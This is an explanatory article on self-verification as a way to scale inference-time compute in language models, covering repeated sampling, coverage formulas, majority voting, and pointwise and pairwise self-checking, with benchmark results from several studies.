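# Self-verification as a way to scale inference-time compute in language models

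## What self-verification adds to repeated sampling

Self-verification is a way to get more correct answers out of a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same question many times and then judges its own answers, and the system submits the one the model rates highest. The model does this without being given the true answer or feedback from a second model or outside program. Self-verification is one of several techniques that use extra computation at inference time, which is when people use a finished model.

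Repeated sampling helps because the answers differ. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A model given the same mathematics question ten times may therefore write ten different solutions, some right and some wrong. Each complete answer is called a candidate, and the model that writes the candidates is called the generator.

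### Finding a correct answer and choosing it

Pass@1 is the probability that a single candidate is correct. Coverage, or pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. This is the success rate of an imaginary system that always recognises a correct candidate when it has one. A real system has to choose a candidate, and it can do so in several ways.

The simplest way to choose among sampled answers is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, in which the system submits the most common final answer. In best-of-N, a verifier scores the N candidates and the system submits the top one. In self-verification, the verifier is the generator itself, given a new prompt to judge whether a solution is right. The verifier can also be a learned verifier, which is a model trained to judge answers, most commonly a reward model that outputs a number for the quality of a response.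 Or it can be an executable verifier, a program that tests the answer. For example, a unit test suite runs code and compares its output with the expected output, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows.

With an executable verifier, sampling more candidates leads almost directly to more solved problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the coding model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, and used each project's own tests to check each attempt. The model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. But most questions people ask language models have no test suite, so a person or a model has to read the candidates and choose one.

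Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, separates the two requirements by writing the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system selects a correct one, given that one exists)

The first factor is coverage, and drawing more candidates raises it. Self-verification is an attempt to raise the second.

### Coverage and uneven difficulty

Suppose that each candidate for one particular problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All N candidates are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

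coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This grows quickly. At p = 0.27, ten candidates give 96%. Even at p = 0.01, three hundred candidates give about 95%.

The formula holds for one problem, but it badly overestimates coverage when p is the average over a whole benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, succeeds in 27% of its attempts on average over 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage at ten candidates would be the 96% above. Iyengar gets 61% by using each problem's own solve rate. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so ten attempts at those add very little coverage.

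Suppose half the problems have p = 0.54 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.27, but coverage at ten candidates is 50%, because nearly every problem in the first half gets solved within a few attempts and none in the second half do. Once an easy problem has a correct candidate, more attempts at it don't raise coverage. For a fixed average p, a wider spread of difficulty means lower coverage at any given N above one.

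So coverage has to be measured problem by problem. Brown and colleagues drew n = 10,000 candidates for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random subset of k candidates would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of subsets in which every candidate is wrong. They averaged over problems only after this step.

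Uneven difficulty also means that sampling more candidates keeps helping for longer. On a single problem, coverage approaches its limit exponentially fast, but over a benchmark with a long tail of hard problems it rises slowly for a very long time, because new problems keep getting their first correct candidate. On the MATH problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 82.9% at 100 candidates and 98.44% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues could fit most of their curves with the form exp(a·k^b), although a few, notably for formal proofs, followed it poorly.

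### From trained verifiers to a pile of unused answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, drew 100 solutions per problem, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second network, the verifier, to predict that label. At test time, the system drew 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier separate to prevent overfitting, though they thought a single model could in principle do both jobs.

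Five months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the trained judge with a vote, choosing the most common final answer among the samples. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or most proofs unless someone supplies a measure of agreement.

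Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to its own solution, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than plain counting, because the probabilities were nearly the same for all solutions and so were of little use as a check. Self-verification instead gives the model its finished solution and asks whether it is correct.

Brown and colleagues then sampled up to 10,000 candidates per problem, and selection became the bottleneck. They tried majority voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With all three, accuracy leveled off at around 100 candidates. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 candidates was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, working from the same public samples, finds that majority-vote accuracy stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%.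 At that coverage, 126 of the 128 problems have at least one correct candidate, but the vote selects a correct one for only about 55. In the product above, the first factor is therefore close to 1 and the second is about 0.44.

The room for improvement is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. MATH counts a candidate as correct if its final answer matches, even if the reasoning is invalid, but a verifier that checks the reasoning should reject such a candidate. With 10,000 candidates, some may match by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that gets 0.27% of single attempts right, still reached 57% coverage on MATH at 10,000 candidates, probably not always through valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues graded 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions by hand on the easier GSM8K and judged over 90% of them logically valid. For the problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time,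 11 of 15 solutions were valid, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem with a faulty answer key. These results are reassuring about moderately rare correct answers, but they don't show whether the reasoning is valid when a model solves a MATH problem only once in 10,000 attempts.

### Why a vote misses rare answers

A majority vote estimates which final answer the model is most likely to give, and more samples only improve that estimate. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. If the correct answer has a 27% share and the wrong ones are scattered, the vote will be right with enough samples. But if the correct answer has a 40% share and one particular mistake has 50%, a larger sample makes the vote more certain to be wrong. When a correct answer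 has only a 1% share and must compete with a popular mistake, more samples push its coverage (the chance that it appears at least once) towards 1 and its chance of winning the vote towards 0.

A checker looks at what a candidate contains, and the number of copies need not matter. One correct solution is enough, provided that it scores above every wrong one. (That condition gets harder to meet as wrong candidates pile up, and a checker that accepts some of them has a limit of its own, the precision ceiling.)

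Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) give a clear example in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They drew 200 solutions from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to a problem from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, and had the same model check each solution 50 times. Only one solution reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 reached 1, so a majority vote would choose 1. But no solution ending in 1 had an average verification score above 0.36, and the solution ending in 601 scored 0.98. The next-highest score was 0.76, for another wrong answer, 6.

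This example was picked to illustrate the point, so the benchmark totals matter more. The table shows how many questions Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly under each way of choosing an answer. Zhao and colleagues used the mathematics and reasoning parts of LiveBench, a general benchmark.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote among 200 | Vote among 1,000 | Self-verification of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
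| AIME (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run. Chance could explain much of the gain of four questions out of 15 on the AIME, and the gain of seven out of 500 on MATH is small. The two LiveBench results are stronger evidence, especially the rise from 75 to 97 on reasoning. The comparison also uses equal numbers of candidates but unequal computation, since the checks require extra. Still, using five times as many votes barely improved the results, as one would expect if voting had already converged.

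### Why checking might be easier than solving

Self-verification assumes that a model can recognise a correct solution that it rarely writes. Researchers usually call this advantage the generation-verification gap, meaning the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

Researchers measure the generation-verification gap in incompatible ways. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, let a model filter its own candidates and subtract the accuracy of all the candidates from the accuracy of those that survive. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which a gap exists whenever any rule for selecting among candidates, including a majority vote, beats a single attempt. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the gap as coverage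 minus the success rate achieved. On the Llama-3-8B-Instruct data, the vote's advantage over one attempt is 43 − 27 = 16 points, while the gap by the third definition is 98 − 43 = 55 points. A larger number means that selection has gained more under the first two definitions, but that it has missed more under the third.

Checking an answer to a reasoning problem may be easier than producing one, because a solver has to find a chain of deductions from the question to the answer, while a checker only has to test whether a given chain holds. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes roughly this argument. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace the idea to the distinction between P and NP in computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. Most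 computer scientists believe, without a proof, that some problems in NP are not in P. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this computational gap from a factual one, akin to the difference between recalling a name and recognising it on a list, and from an aesthetic one, as when a reader admires prose he could not have written.

The computational argument concerns how many steps an ideal procedure needs, and a particular model may not have learned that procedure. Song and colleagues found this with Sudoku, a standard example of a task that is hard to do but easy to check when the grid can be any size. They gave Qwen-2 models 288 puzzles on 4 × 4 grids. Filtering by the model's own verdicts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but raised it from about 9% to about 26% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Song and colleagues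 suggest, after seeing the results, that most models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku. A 4 × 4 grid is also too small for the theoretical difference between solving and checking to matter much.

Studies disagree on whether models can verify simple facts better than they can produce them. Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia, because a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor confirm it, and they found gains below one percentage point at every model size on 3,610 questions. Davidson and colleagues report a clear gap in a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4. It was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. In Davidson and colleagues' training experiments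 with invented facts, models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and the difference shrank with further exposure. A gap may therefore exist only for facts that a model has partly learned.

The two experiments also differ in whose answers the models judged, which matters for self-verification. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false basketball scores, which were corrupted versions of the true ones. GPT 5.4 would presumably be more likely to accept a wrong score it had produced itself. Davidson and colleagues also did not test best-of-N.

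## Scoring each candidate separately

The most direct form of self-verification is pointwise checking, in which the model judges each candidate separately and the system submits the one with the best score. A single verdict is unreliable because it is randomly sampled, like any other output, so the model may accept a solution on one check and reject it on the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore sampled 50 verdicts on every candidate and averaged them.

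### From 200 candidates to one answer

Their procedure needs only an ordinary language model and a fixed set of checking prompts. For each question:

1. The model writes 200 candidates independently, at temperature 1.5.
2. The model checks each candidate in 50 separate conversations, each of which ends with a yes or no on whether the final answer is correct.
3. The system averages the verdicts, so a candidate that the model accepts in 40 of the 50 conversations scores 0.80.
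4. The system submits the highest scorer, unless the leaders are within 0.05 of each other and disagree, in which case the model compares them in pairs.

The full version takes 10,000 checking conversations per question, and Zhao and colleagues ran it only on the AIME. On the other benchmarks, they first ran a smaller round of checks. The model gave each candidate 10 preliminary verdicts, and the system discarded any candidate with an average below 0.2, or fewer than two acceptances. If more than 15 candidates shared a final answer, only the best 15 went on to the full check. This cut the text the model had to write by about 70%. The preliminary round can lose a correct candidate. One that the model accepts 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of being discarded in this round, though it was unlikely to finish first anyway.

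The high temperature does not seem to matter much. In a smaller trial on 100 MATH training questions, with 20 candidates and 20 verdicts each, the system answered between 79 and 82 correctly at every sampling temperature from 0.2 to 2.0.

The checking conversation takes roughly 13,000 tokens for an AIME question. The model first rewrites the candidate in the style of a mathematics paper. It breaks the solution into lemmas (small claims, each proved separately), writes a main proof that derives the final answer from them, and then proves each lemma in detail. While rewriting, the model is prompted to presume that the candidate is right and to make the best case for it. The model looks for mistakes only after this, going through the proofs sentence by sentence and listing suspicious claims.

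For each suspicious claim, the model then checks whether the final answer depends on it, tries to prove it, and, if that fails, tries to prove a corrected version. If the correction changes the final answer or invalidates the approach, the model reports a fatal error. A candidate with a harmless mistake can still pass because the model is judging the final answer.

One of the published examples shows why rewriting might help. An AIME question asks how many rectangles fit inside a regular 12-sided polygon if each side of the rectangle must lie on a side or diagonal of the polygon. The answer is 315. The candidate starts and abandons several counts, then divides 594 by 3 to get 198. In the rewritten version, a lemma has to include the calculation behind 594, which is 12² × 11 / 4 × ½ × ½. When the model works this out for the proof, it gets 99 instead of 594. The original contained the same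 false equation, but at the end of a paragraph full of false starts.

Rewriting a candidate can also add false support for a bad step. In another example, a logic puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, the candidate includes the unsupported claim that Zara must be lying because Jaxon is. The rewritten version turns this claim into a lemma and adds a proof, which relies on Jaxon being Zara's neighbour, a fact that isn't in the puzzle. The bad step is now easier to find, but a careless check could mistake the invented fact for a given one.

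### Why one good candidate can beat 124 bad ones

The AIME question on which self-verification found a single correct candidate among 200 is Problem 11 of the second 2024 exam. It asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) with

a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000

The long sum equals (a + b + c)(ab + bc + ca) − 3abc. Substituting 300 for a + b + c and rearranging gives

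(100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0

So at least one of the three numbers is 100, and the other two add up to 200. There are 201 ways to do that for each of the three positions, or 603 in all. This counts (100, 100, 100) three times instead of once, so the answer is 601.

A solver who finds (100, 100, 100) and stops gets the common wrong answer, 1, though the candidates may have gone wrong in other ways. A checker can refute this answer with one counterexample, such as (0, 100, 200), which adds up to 300 and has a long sum of 100² × 200 + 200² × 100 = 6,000,000. Finding all 601 triples is much harder than noticing that there is more than one, so this problem suits self-verification unusually well.

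One verdict per candidate would not have been enough. The 124 candidates ending in 1 passed up to 36% of their checks. If the model had checked every candidate only once, as many as 75 wrong ones would have passed on average, and the system would have had to pick among them and the correct one. With 50 verdicts per candidate, the random error in a score near 0.76 is about 0.06, so the correct candidate's lead over its nearest rival, 0.98 to 0.76, is unlikely to be due to chance.

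### Where the gains came from

The benchmark totals for the complete procedure include the final pairwise comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also report results for pointwise checking alone, without these comparisons. All figures below except o1-preview's are for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 200 candidates.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Separate scores only | Complete procedure | o1-preview, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
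| AIME (15 questions) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 460 | 457 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 | 95 |

On MATH, separate scoring did slightly worse than the vote. It accounted for nearly all of the benefit on LiveBench Reasoning, but only 7 of the 17 additional correct answers on LiveBench Math.

Zhao and colleagues emphasize the comparison with o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. With self-verification, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, scored higher on all four benchmarks. But it led by only one question on the AIME and two on LiveBench Reasoning, in single runs. Its lead on MATH was wide, but a majority vote already put it 32 questions ahead of o1-preview there, so self-verification accounts for little of that lead.

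The o1-preview scores are also published figures. When Zhao and colleagues ran the model themselves, it scored 26% instead of 44% on the AIME, and 77% instead of 67% on LiveBench Reasoning. At 77%, o1-preview would have answered about 108 of the 140 reasoning questions correctly, well above Gemini's 97. A safer conclusion is that thousands of checks brought an ordinary model roughly level with an early reasoning model that made one attempt.

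The LiveBench totals combine quite different tasks. The complete procedure raised the number of correct answers from 37 to 45 out of 49 on liar-and-truth-teller puzzles, from 23 to 31 out of 46 on puzzles about matching people to their attributes, and from 47 to 59 out of 71 on questions from mathematics competitions. It did not help on the Olympiad task, where it solved 10 of the 44 questions (22.7%), compared with 11 (25.0%) for voting.

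Zhao and colleagues blame the format of the Olympiad task. Each question gives a proof with its formulas removed and a numbered set of formulas. The answer is a list of numbers showing which formula goes in each gap, with up to 36 numbers in the example they print. The checking prompts tell the model to state the final answer as a theorem, which makes little sense for such a list. This explanation is plausible, though they did not try a prompt written for the task. It suggests that even a procedure that requires no training needs prompts suited to the kind of answer.

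The gains were smaller with a weaker model. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, as both generator and verifier, the complete procedure beat voting 5 to 3 on the AIME, 445 to 440 on MATH and 104 to 92 on LiveBench Math. They tied at 84 on LiveBench Reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues also had Flash judge Pro's candidates, which is no longer self-verification. Flash chose correctly on 119 LiveBench Math questions and 84 LiveBench Reasoning questions, compared with 135 and 97 when Pro judged its own candidates. A good part of the benefit therefore depends on how capable the judge is, not just on whether the 200 candidates include a correct answer.

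### Which checking instructions matter

To test whether the elaborate prompts helped, Zhao and colleagues compared four versions on candidate solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. They used 1,080 candidates for 54 of the hardest MATH training questions and 120 candidates for six questions from the 2023 AIME. The model checked each candidate 20 times, and a candidate was rejected if the number of checks that found an error exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that correct candidates were rejected at about the same rate as incorrect ones were accepted.

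Two rates describe a verifier of this kind. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The paper's own labels are easy to misread, because it treats finding an error as the positive result. Its "false positive" is a correct solution that the model rejected, and its "false negative" is a wrong solution that the model accepted. In the terms used here, the results are:

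| Checking prompt | MATH: true acceptance | MATH: false acceptance | AIME: true acceptance | AIME: false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 86% | 17% | 93% | 7% |
| Shortened | 83% | 17% | 93% | 7% |
| No rewriting | 84% | 18% | 89% | 12% |
| Split into separate conversations | 81% | 23% | 89% | 14% |

Rewriting made little difference on MATH, where leaving it out lowered true acceptance by two points and raised false acceptance by one. The difference was larger on the AIME, but that result comes from 120 candidates for just six questions, so it could easily depend on one or two questions. The evidence that rewriting matters is weaker than the paper's emphasis on it suggests.

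Having the model check pieces of a solution in separate conversations was more clearly harmful. On MATH, it rejected more correct candidates and accepted more wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration. The model may wrongly accept or reject a step when it can't see what came before it.

Even the best of these rates would not be enough with a simple pass mark. If one candidate in 200 is correct, as in Problem 11, and the false acceptance rate is 7%, about 14 wrong candidates would pass alongside the correct one. The procedure can still work because it ranks candidates by their average score, and the correct one may score well above the others that pass.

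### Why more candidates can make selection easier

A larger pool also holds more wrong candidates that might get the top score by mistake. To separate this effect from the growth in coverage, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions where at least one of the candidates drawn had the correct final answer. Coverage is 100% on those questions, so any change in accuracy has to come from selection.

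Accuracy rose when they increased the number of candidates and kept the number of verdicts per candidate at 50, even though the verifier had more chances to make a mistake. They call this implicit scaling and attribute it to differences in quality among correct candidates. A candidate that reaches the right answer but skips a difficult step or contains a harmless error gets a mediocre score. With more candidates, there is a better chance that a correct one is clear and rigorous enough to score near the top.

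A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, but only a fifth of those are clearly written. The clear, correct candidates score 0.95, the other correct ones score 0.60, and all the wrong ones score 0.70. The system then succeeds when at least one candidate is both correct and clearly written, and 2% of candidates meet both conditions.

| Candidates drawn | Chance of at least one correct | Chance of at least one clear and correct | Accuracy when at least one is correct |
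|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 28% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 98% | 98% |

In this example, the verifier gives each kind of candidate the same score whether the pool has 10 candidates or 200, so it gets no better at judging any particular solution. "Verification accuracy" improves only in that the system chooses a correct candidate more often, because the larger pool contains one that is easier to recognise.

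The measurement has two limitations. To reduce noise, Zhao and colleagues left out every question that the vote among 200 candidates got right, and those where 50 random candidates would almost certainly be all correct or all wrong. The result therefore covers only questions on which voting fails, and we can't tell from it whether extra candidates would mislead the verifier when the most common answer was right. Zhao and colleagues also averaged over 20 random subsets of a single run, but at 200 candidates every subset is the same, so that end of the curve depends on one sample of candidates.

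Lucky guesses could account for part of the rise. A liar-and-truth-teller puzzle has three yes-or-no answers, so a random guess is right one time in eight. In a small pool, the only "correct" candidate may be a guess with bad reasoning, and a good verifier should give it a low score. A larger pool is more likely to include a correct candidate with sound reasoning. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' explanation, but it would mean that some failures at small sample sizes count as failures only because the benchmark grades just the answers.

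However, the set of questions gets harder as the pool grows, because difficult questions are included only once a rare correct candidate has appeared. That should lower accuracy, so the rise is more impressive.

Implicit scaling also depends on the score. The best correct candidates have to outscore the best wrong ones, or a larger pool will lower accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model, on 120 questions from recent mathematics competitions. A response picked at random was correct 75.56% of the time. Choosing the response with the highest average log probability out of 80 (the one whose tokens the model rated most likely) lowered accuracy to 65.83%, even though coverage went up. This doesn't contradict the Gemini result, because that score came from checking conversations rather than token probabilities,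 but it does mean that implicit scaling can't be assumed for a new scoring method without testing.

Zhao and colleagues expect self-verification to improve as models do, because better models write sounder and more convincing solutions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that verifiers recognise correct responses more reliably on easier problems, which fits this prediction if a better model finds a given problem easier. But it also reports that the mistakes of stronger generators are harder to detect. Since a stronger model's wrong solutions are also more convincing, whether self-verification improves probably depends on the task.

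### Results with newer models

Several studies have since tested parts of this approach on models from 2025 or later, but none described here repeats the whole procedure with 50 verdicts and theorem-style rewriting.

Some evidence supports increasing the number of candidates and the number of verdicts per candidate together. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy grew most when they increased both at once, and it had not levelled off at 200 candidates with 50 verdicts each. *Heimdall* (2025) finds that increasing either number improves accuracy, but it uses a model trained specifically for verification.

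The method of combining repeated verdicts also matters. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tested repeated checks of olympiad-style proofs and found that taking the majority verdict was almost useless. Language models usually miss an error in a proof, so most checks of a flawed proof will pass it. Rejecting a proof when any one check finds an error worked much better.

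The averages in the Gemini experiments fall between these rules. A majority rule treats a candidate that passes 30 of 50 checks the same as one that passes 49, whereas an average scores the second much higher. Averaging can therefore lower a candidate's score for an error that only a minority of checks detect, but it still fails if every check misses the same error.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of pointwise self-verification, in which the model gives each candidate one rating from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate fixes for each of the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite, then rated each fix using only the issue description and the proposed change. Submitting the top-rated fix resolved 28.3% of the issues, compared with 26.3% for always submitting the first, a gain of about six issues.

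The gain may be so small partly because the ratings bunch at the top of the scale. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rated 12 of its 16 candidates 10 out of 10, although only four were correct, and the one it chose was too slow to pass. On another, it gave the only correct candidate an 8 and a wrong one a 10. Singh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, but they say the problem recurs.

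Averaging many verdicts would separate some of the tied candidates. It would not help with the 8 and the 10 if the model consistently scored the wrong solution higher. The Gemini 1.5 Pro scores were also close together. On MATH, the top three candidates averaged nearly 0.90, which is probably why separate scoring couldn't beat the vote there.

In mathematics, newer models also make voting harder to improve on. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model that gets 67.0% of AIME 2024 questions right in one attempt. Voting among 32 candidates raised this to 83.4%, while choosing the candidate with the best score gave 79.1%. Voting was also more accurate on LiveBench Math, at 67.0% to 64.1%. A separately trained verifier scored the candidates, so this isn't direct evidence about self-verification. But when a model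 is right two times out of three, the correct answer is usually the most common one, and choosing the top-scoring candidate ignores how many candidates agree.

Self-verification can help more when correct answers stay rare or don't repeat. *FineVerify* (2026) applies it to agents that search through documents to answer difficult questions. Many of these agents' answers are plausible but wrong, and accuracy under majority voting barely changed as the number of attempts grew. FineVerify breaks the question into smaller ones and checks whether the evidence supports the candidate answer on each. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for such agents, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. FineVerify's advantage over methods that give each candidate one overall score grew with the number of attempts.

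Splitting up the check made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, possibly because the prompt divided the candidate's reasoning, where each step depends on earlier ones. FineVerify instead divides the question into requirements that a checker can look up more or less independently.

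## Comparing candidates with each other

When most ratings are near the top of the scale, the system has little basis for choosing between candidates. Pairwise checking avoids this by showing the model two solutions to the same problem in one prompt and asking which is more likely to be right, so the model doesn't have to score either one.

### Why a second candidate helps

In the programming problem discussed earlier, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 candidates full marks. Nine of those 12 were wrong, and one of the four correct candidates got a 3. The task is to match elements to groups by divisibility. The top-rated candidate tries every element for every group, which gives the right output on small examples but takes too long on large ones. This flaw becomes apparent only in comparison with a candidate that lists the divisors of each group size and finishes far sooner. Singh and colleagues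 attribute the bunched ratings to the lack of a reference point. The model rates each candidate in a separate conversation, so a 10 in one may not mean the same as a 10 in another.

In a second problem, the program must find a run of exactly k identical characters, so it has to check that the next character, at position i + k, is different. One wrong candidate instead checks position i + k − 1, which is still inside the run. The model gave it 10 out of 10, the same score it gave all 14 correct candidates. Comparing it with a correct candidate reveals the difference in the index, which shows the checker where to look. Pairwise comparison ranked both wrong candidates last.

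Zhao and colleagues make the same argument about reasoning in general. Language models often overlook a mistake when they have to search for it, but they can recognise it when told where it is. If two solutions have different final answers and one is right, the other must go wrong somewhere the two differ. But if both contain the same mistake, comparing them doesn't reveal it.

To break ties among its three leading candidates, the system compares them in pairs. In each conversation, the model finds the points where two solutions diverge and decides which solution is right at each one. The system repeats every match-up 100 times and submits the candidate that wins the most match-ups. The three pairs add 300 conversations to the 10,000 that scoring candidates separately can take.

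On MATH, comparing candidates raised the number of correct answers from 457 out of 500, just below the majority vote, to 467, just above it. At least one of the 200 candidates was right on about 495 questions, so separate scoring had missed about 38 that it could have got right. Comparison gained a net ten. Zhao and colleagues find that comparisons help most when the model gives too many candidates high scores, as it did on MATH.

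### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparing every pair soon becomes expensive. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. V1-Infer, the procedure that Singh and colleagues propose, uses one to three comparisons per candidate, so at most 48 for a pool of 16. It works like this:

1. The model reads the problem and two candidates, reasons about both, and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie.
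2. The system gives the comparison a confidence weight based on the margin between the ratings: w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, 0.1). A 10–1 result has a weight of 1, and a 6–5 result has a weight of 0.11. Since ratings are whole numbers, the 0.1 minimum applies only to ties.
3. Each candidate's score is its weighted win rate, μ = Σ(w × v) / Σw, summed over its comparisons. Here v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
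4. In the coverage phase, the system pairs candidates at random, then finds another opponent for any candidate that has had fewer than two, choosing the one with the closest score.
5. The remaining comparisons follow the Swiss system, a format from chess tournaments in which players with similar scores meet and nobody is eliminated. The system sorts the candidates by score and pairs near-equals, looking at most eight places down the ranking and preferring pairs that haven't met.

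Each comparison gives two candidates an opponent, so the coverage phase takes about 16 comparisons for 16 candidates. At the lowest budget, that leaves almost nothing for the Swiss phase.

Here is a made-up example with four candidates, of which only B is correct:

| Phase | Pair | Ratings | Winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, first round | A and B | 8, 7 | A | 1/9 |
| Coverage, first round | C and D | 9, 5 | C | 4/9 |
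| Coverage, second round | A and C | 6, 8 | C | 2/9 |
| Coverage, second round | B and D | 9, 2 | B | 7/9 |
| Swiss | B and C | 9, 3 | B | 6/9 |
| Swiss | A and D | 7, 4 | A | 3/9 |

After the coverage phase, C has a score of 1.00, B has 0.88, A has 0.33 and D has 0. The Swiss phase therefore pairs C with B, the closest to it in score, and A with D. The final scores are 13/14 = 0.93 for B, 4/6 = 0.67 for A, 6/12 = 0.50 for C and 0 for D. If every win counted equally, A, B and C would tie with two wins each, because all three beat D, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. B comes first because its only loss was by a single point. Every pair meets in this example because four candidates make only six pairs, but in a pool of 16 most pairs never meet.

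The weights use the model's margin as a measure of confidence, so a wrong verdict with a large margin distorts the totals most. They also don't account for the opponent's strength, and more than half of B's total came from beating D, the weakest candidate. The Swiss phase partly corrects for this by pairing the leaders with strong opponents.

### What V1-Infer gains

V1-Infer solved 73.3% of the 165 programming problems in CodeContests when choosing among 16 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Rating each candidate separately and picking the highest-rated one solved 66.1%, or 12 fewer problems. On HMMT, a high-school mathematics tournament, the gain was 10 percentage points, which is probably about three problems because HMMT sets are small. With candidates from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the gain was 6.7 points on both benchmarks.

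The benefit depends on how difficult the problems are. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 99.3% of the easy problems in one attempt. On the hard ones, accuracy rose from 40.2% with one attempt to 63.9% with 16 candidates and 48 comparisons. This gain combines the effects of sampling more candidates and comparing them, because the 40.2% baseline involves no selection.

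On SWE-bench Lite, where separate ratings had barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing its eight candidate fixes in pairs helped more:

| How the system chose a fix | Issues resolved (of 300) |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 26.3% |
| Best separate rating | 28.3% |
| V1-Infer | 33.3% |

When candidates have tied ratings, Singh and colleagues' implementation picks the earliest one. With many ties, it often returns the first fix, which probably explains why rating candidates separately did little better than always submitting the first fix.

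Choosing the pairs carefully seems to matter less. With 48 comparisons on LiveCodeBench, V1-Infer reached 76.3% and random pairing reached 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131.

V1-Infer can use three times as many checking calls as separate ratings, and each call includes two solutions. Singh and colleagues also ran a test with 64 calls in total for each method, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% with pairs and 33% with separate ratings across the programming benchmarks. But the version with separate ratings used its extra calls to generate and rate 16 more candidates, so each candidate still had only one rating. A fairer comparison would have kept 16 candidates and averaged three ratings for each, since averaging can break ties. The results on mathematics also lack a comparison with majority voting, which is often hard to beat there.

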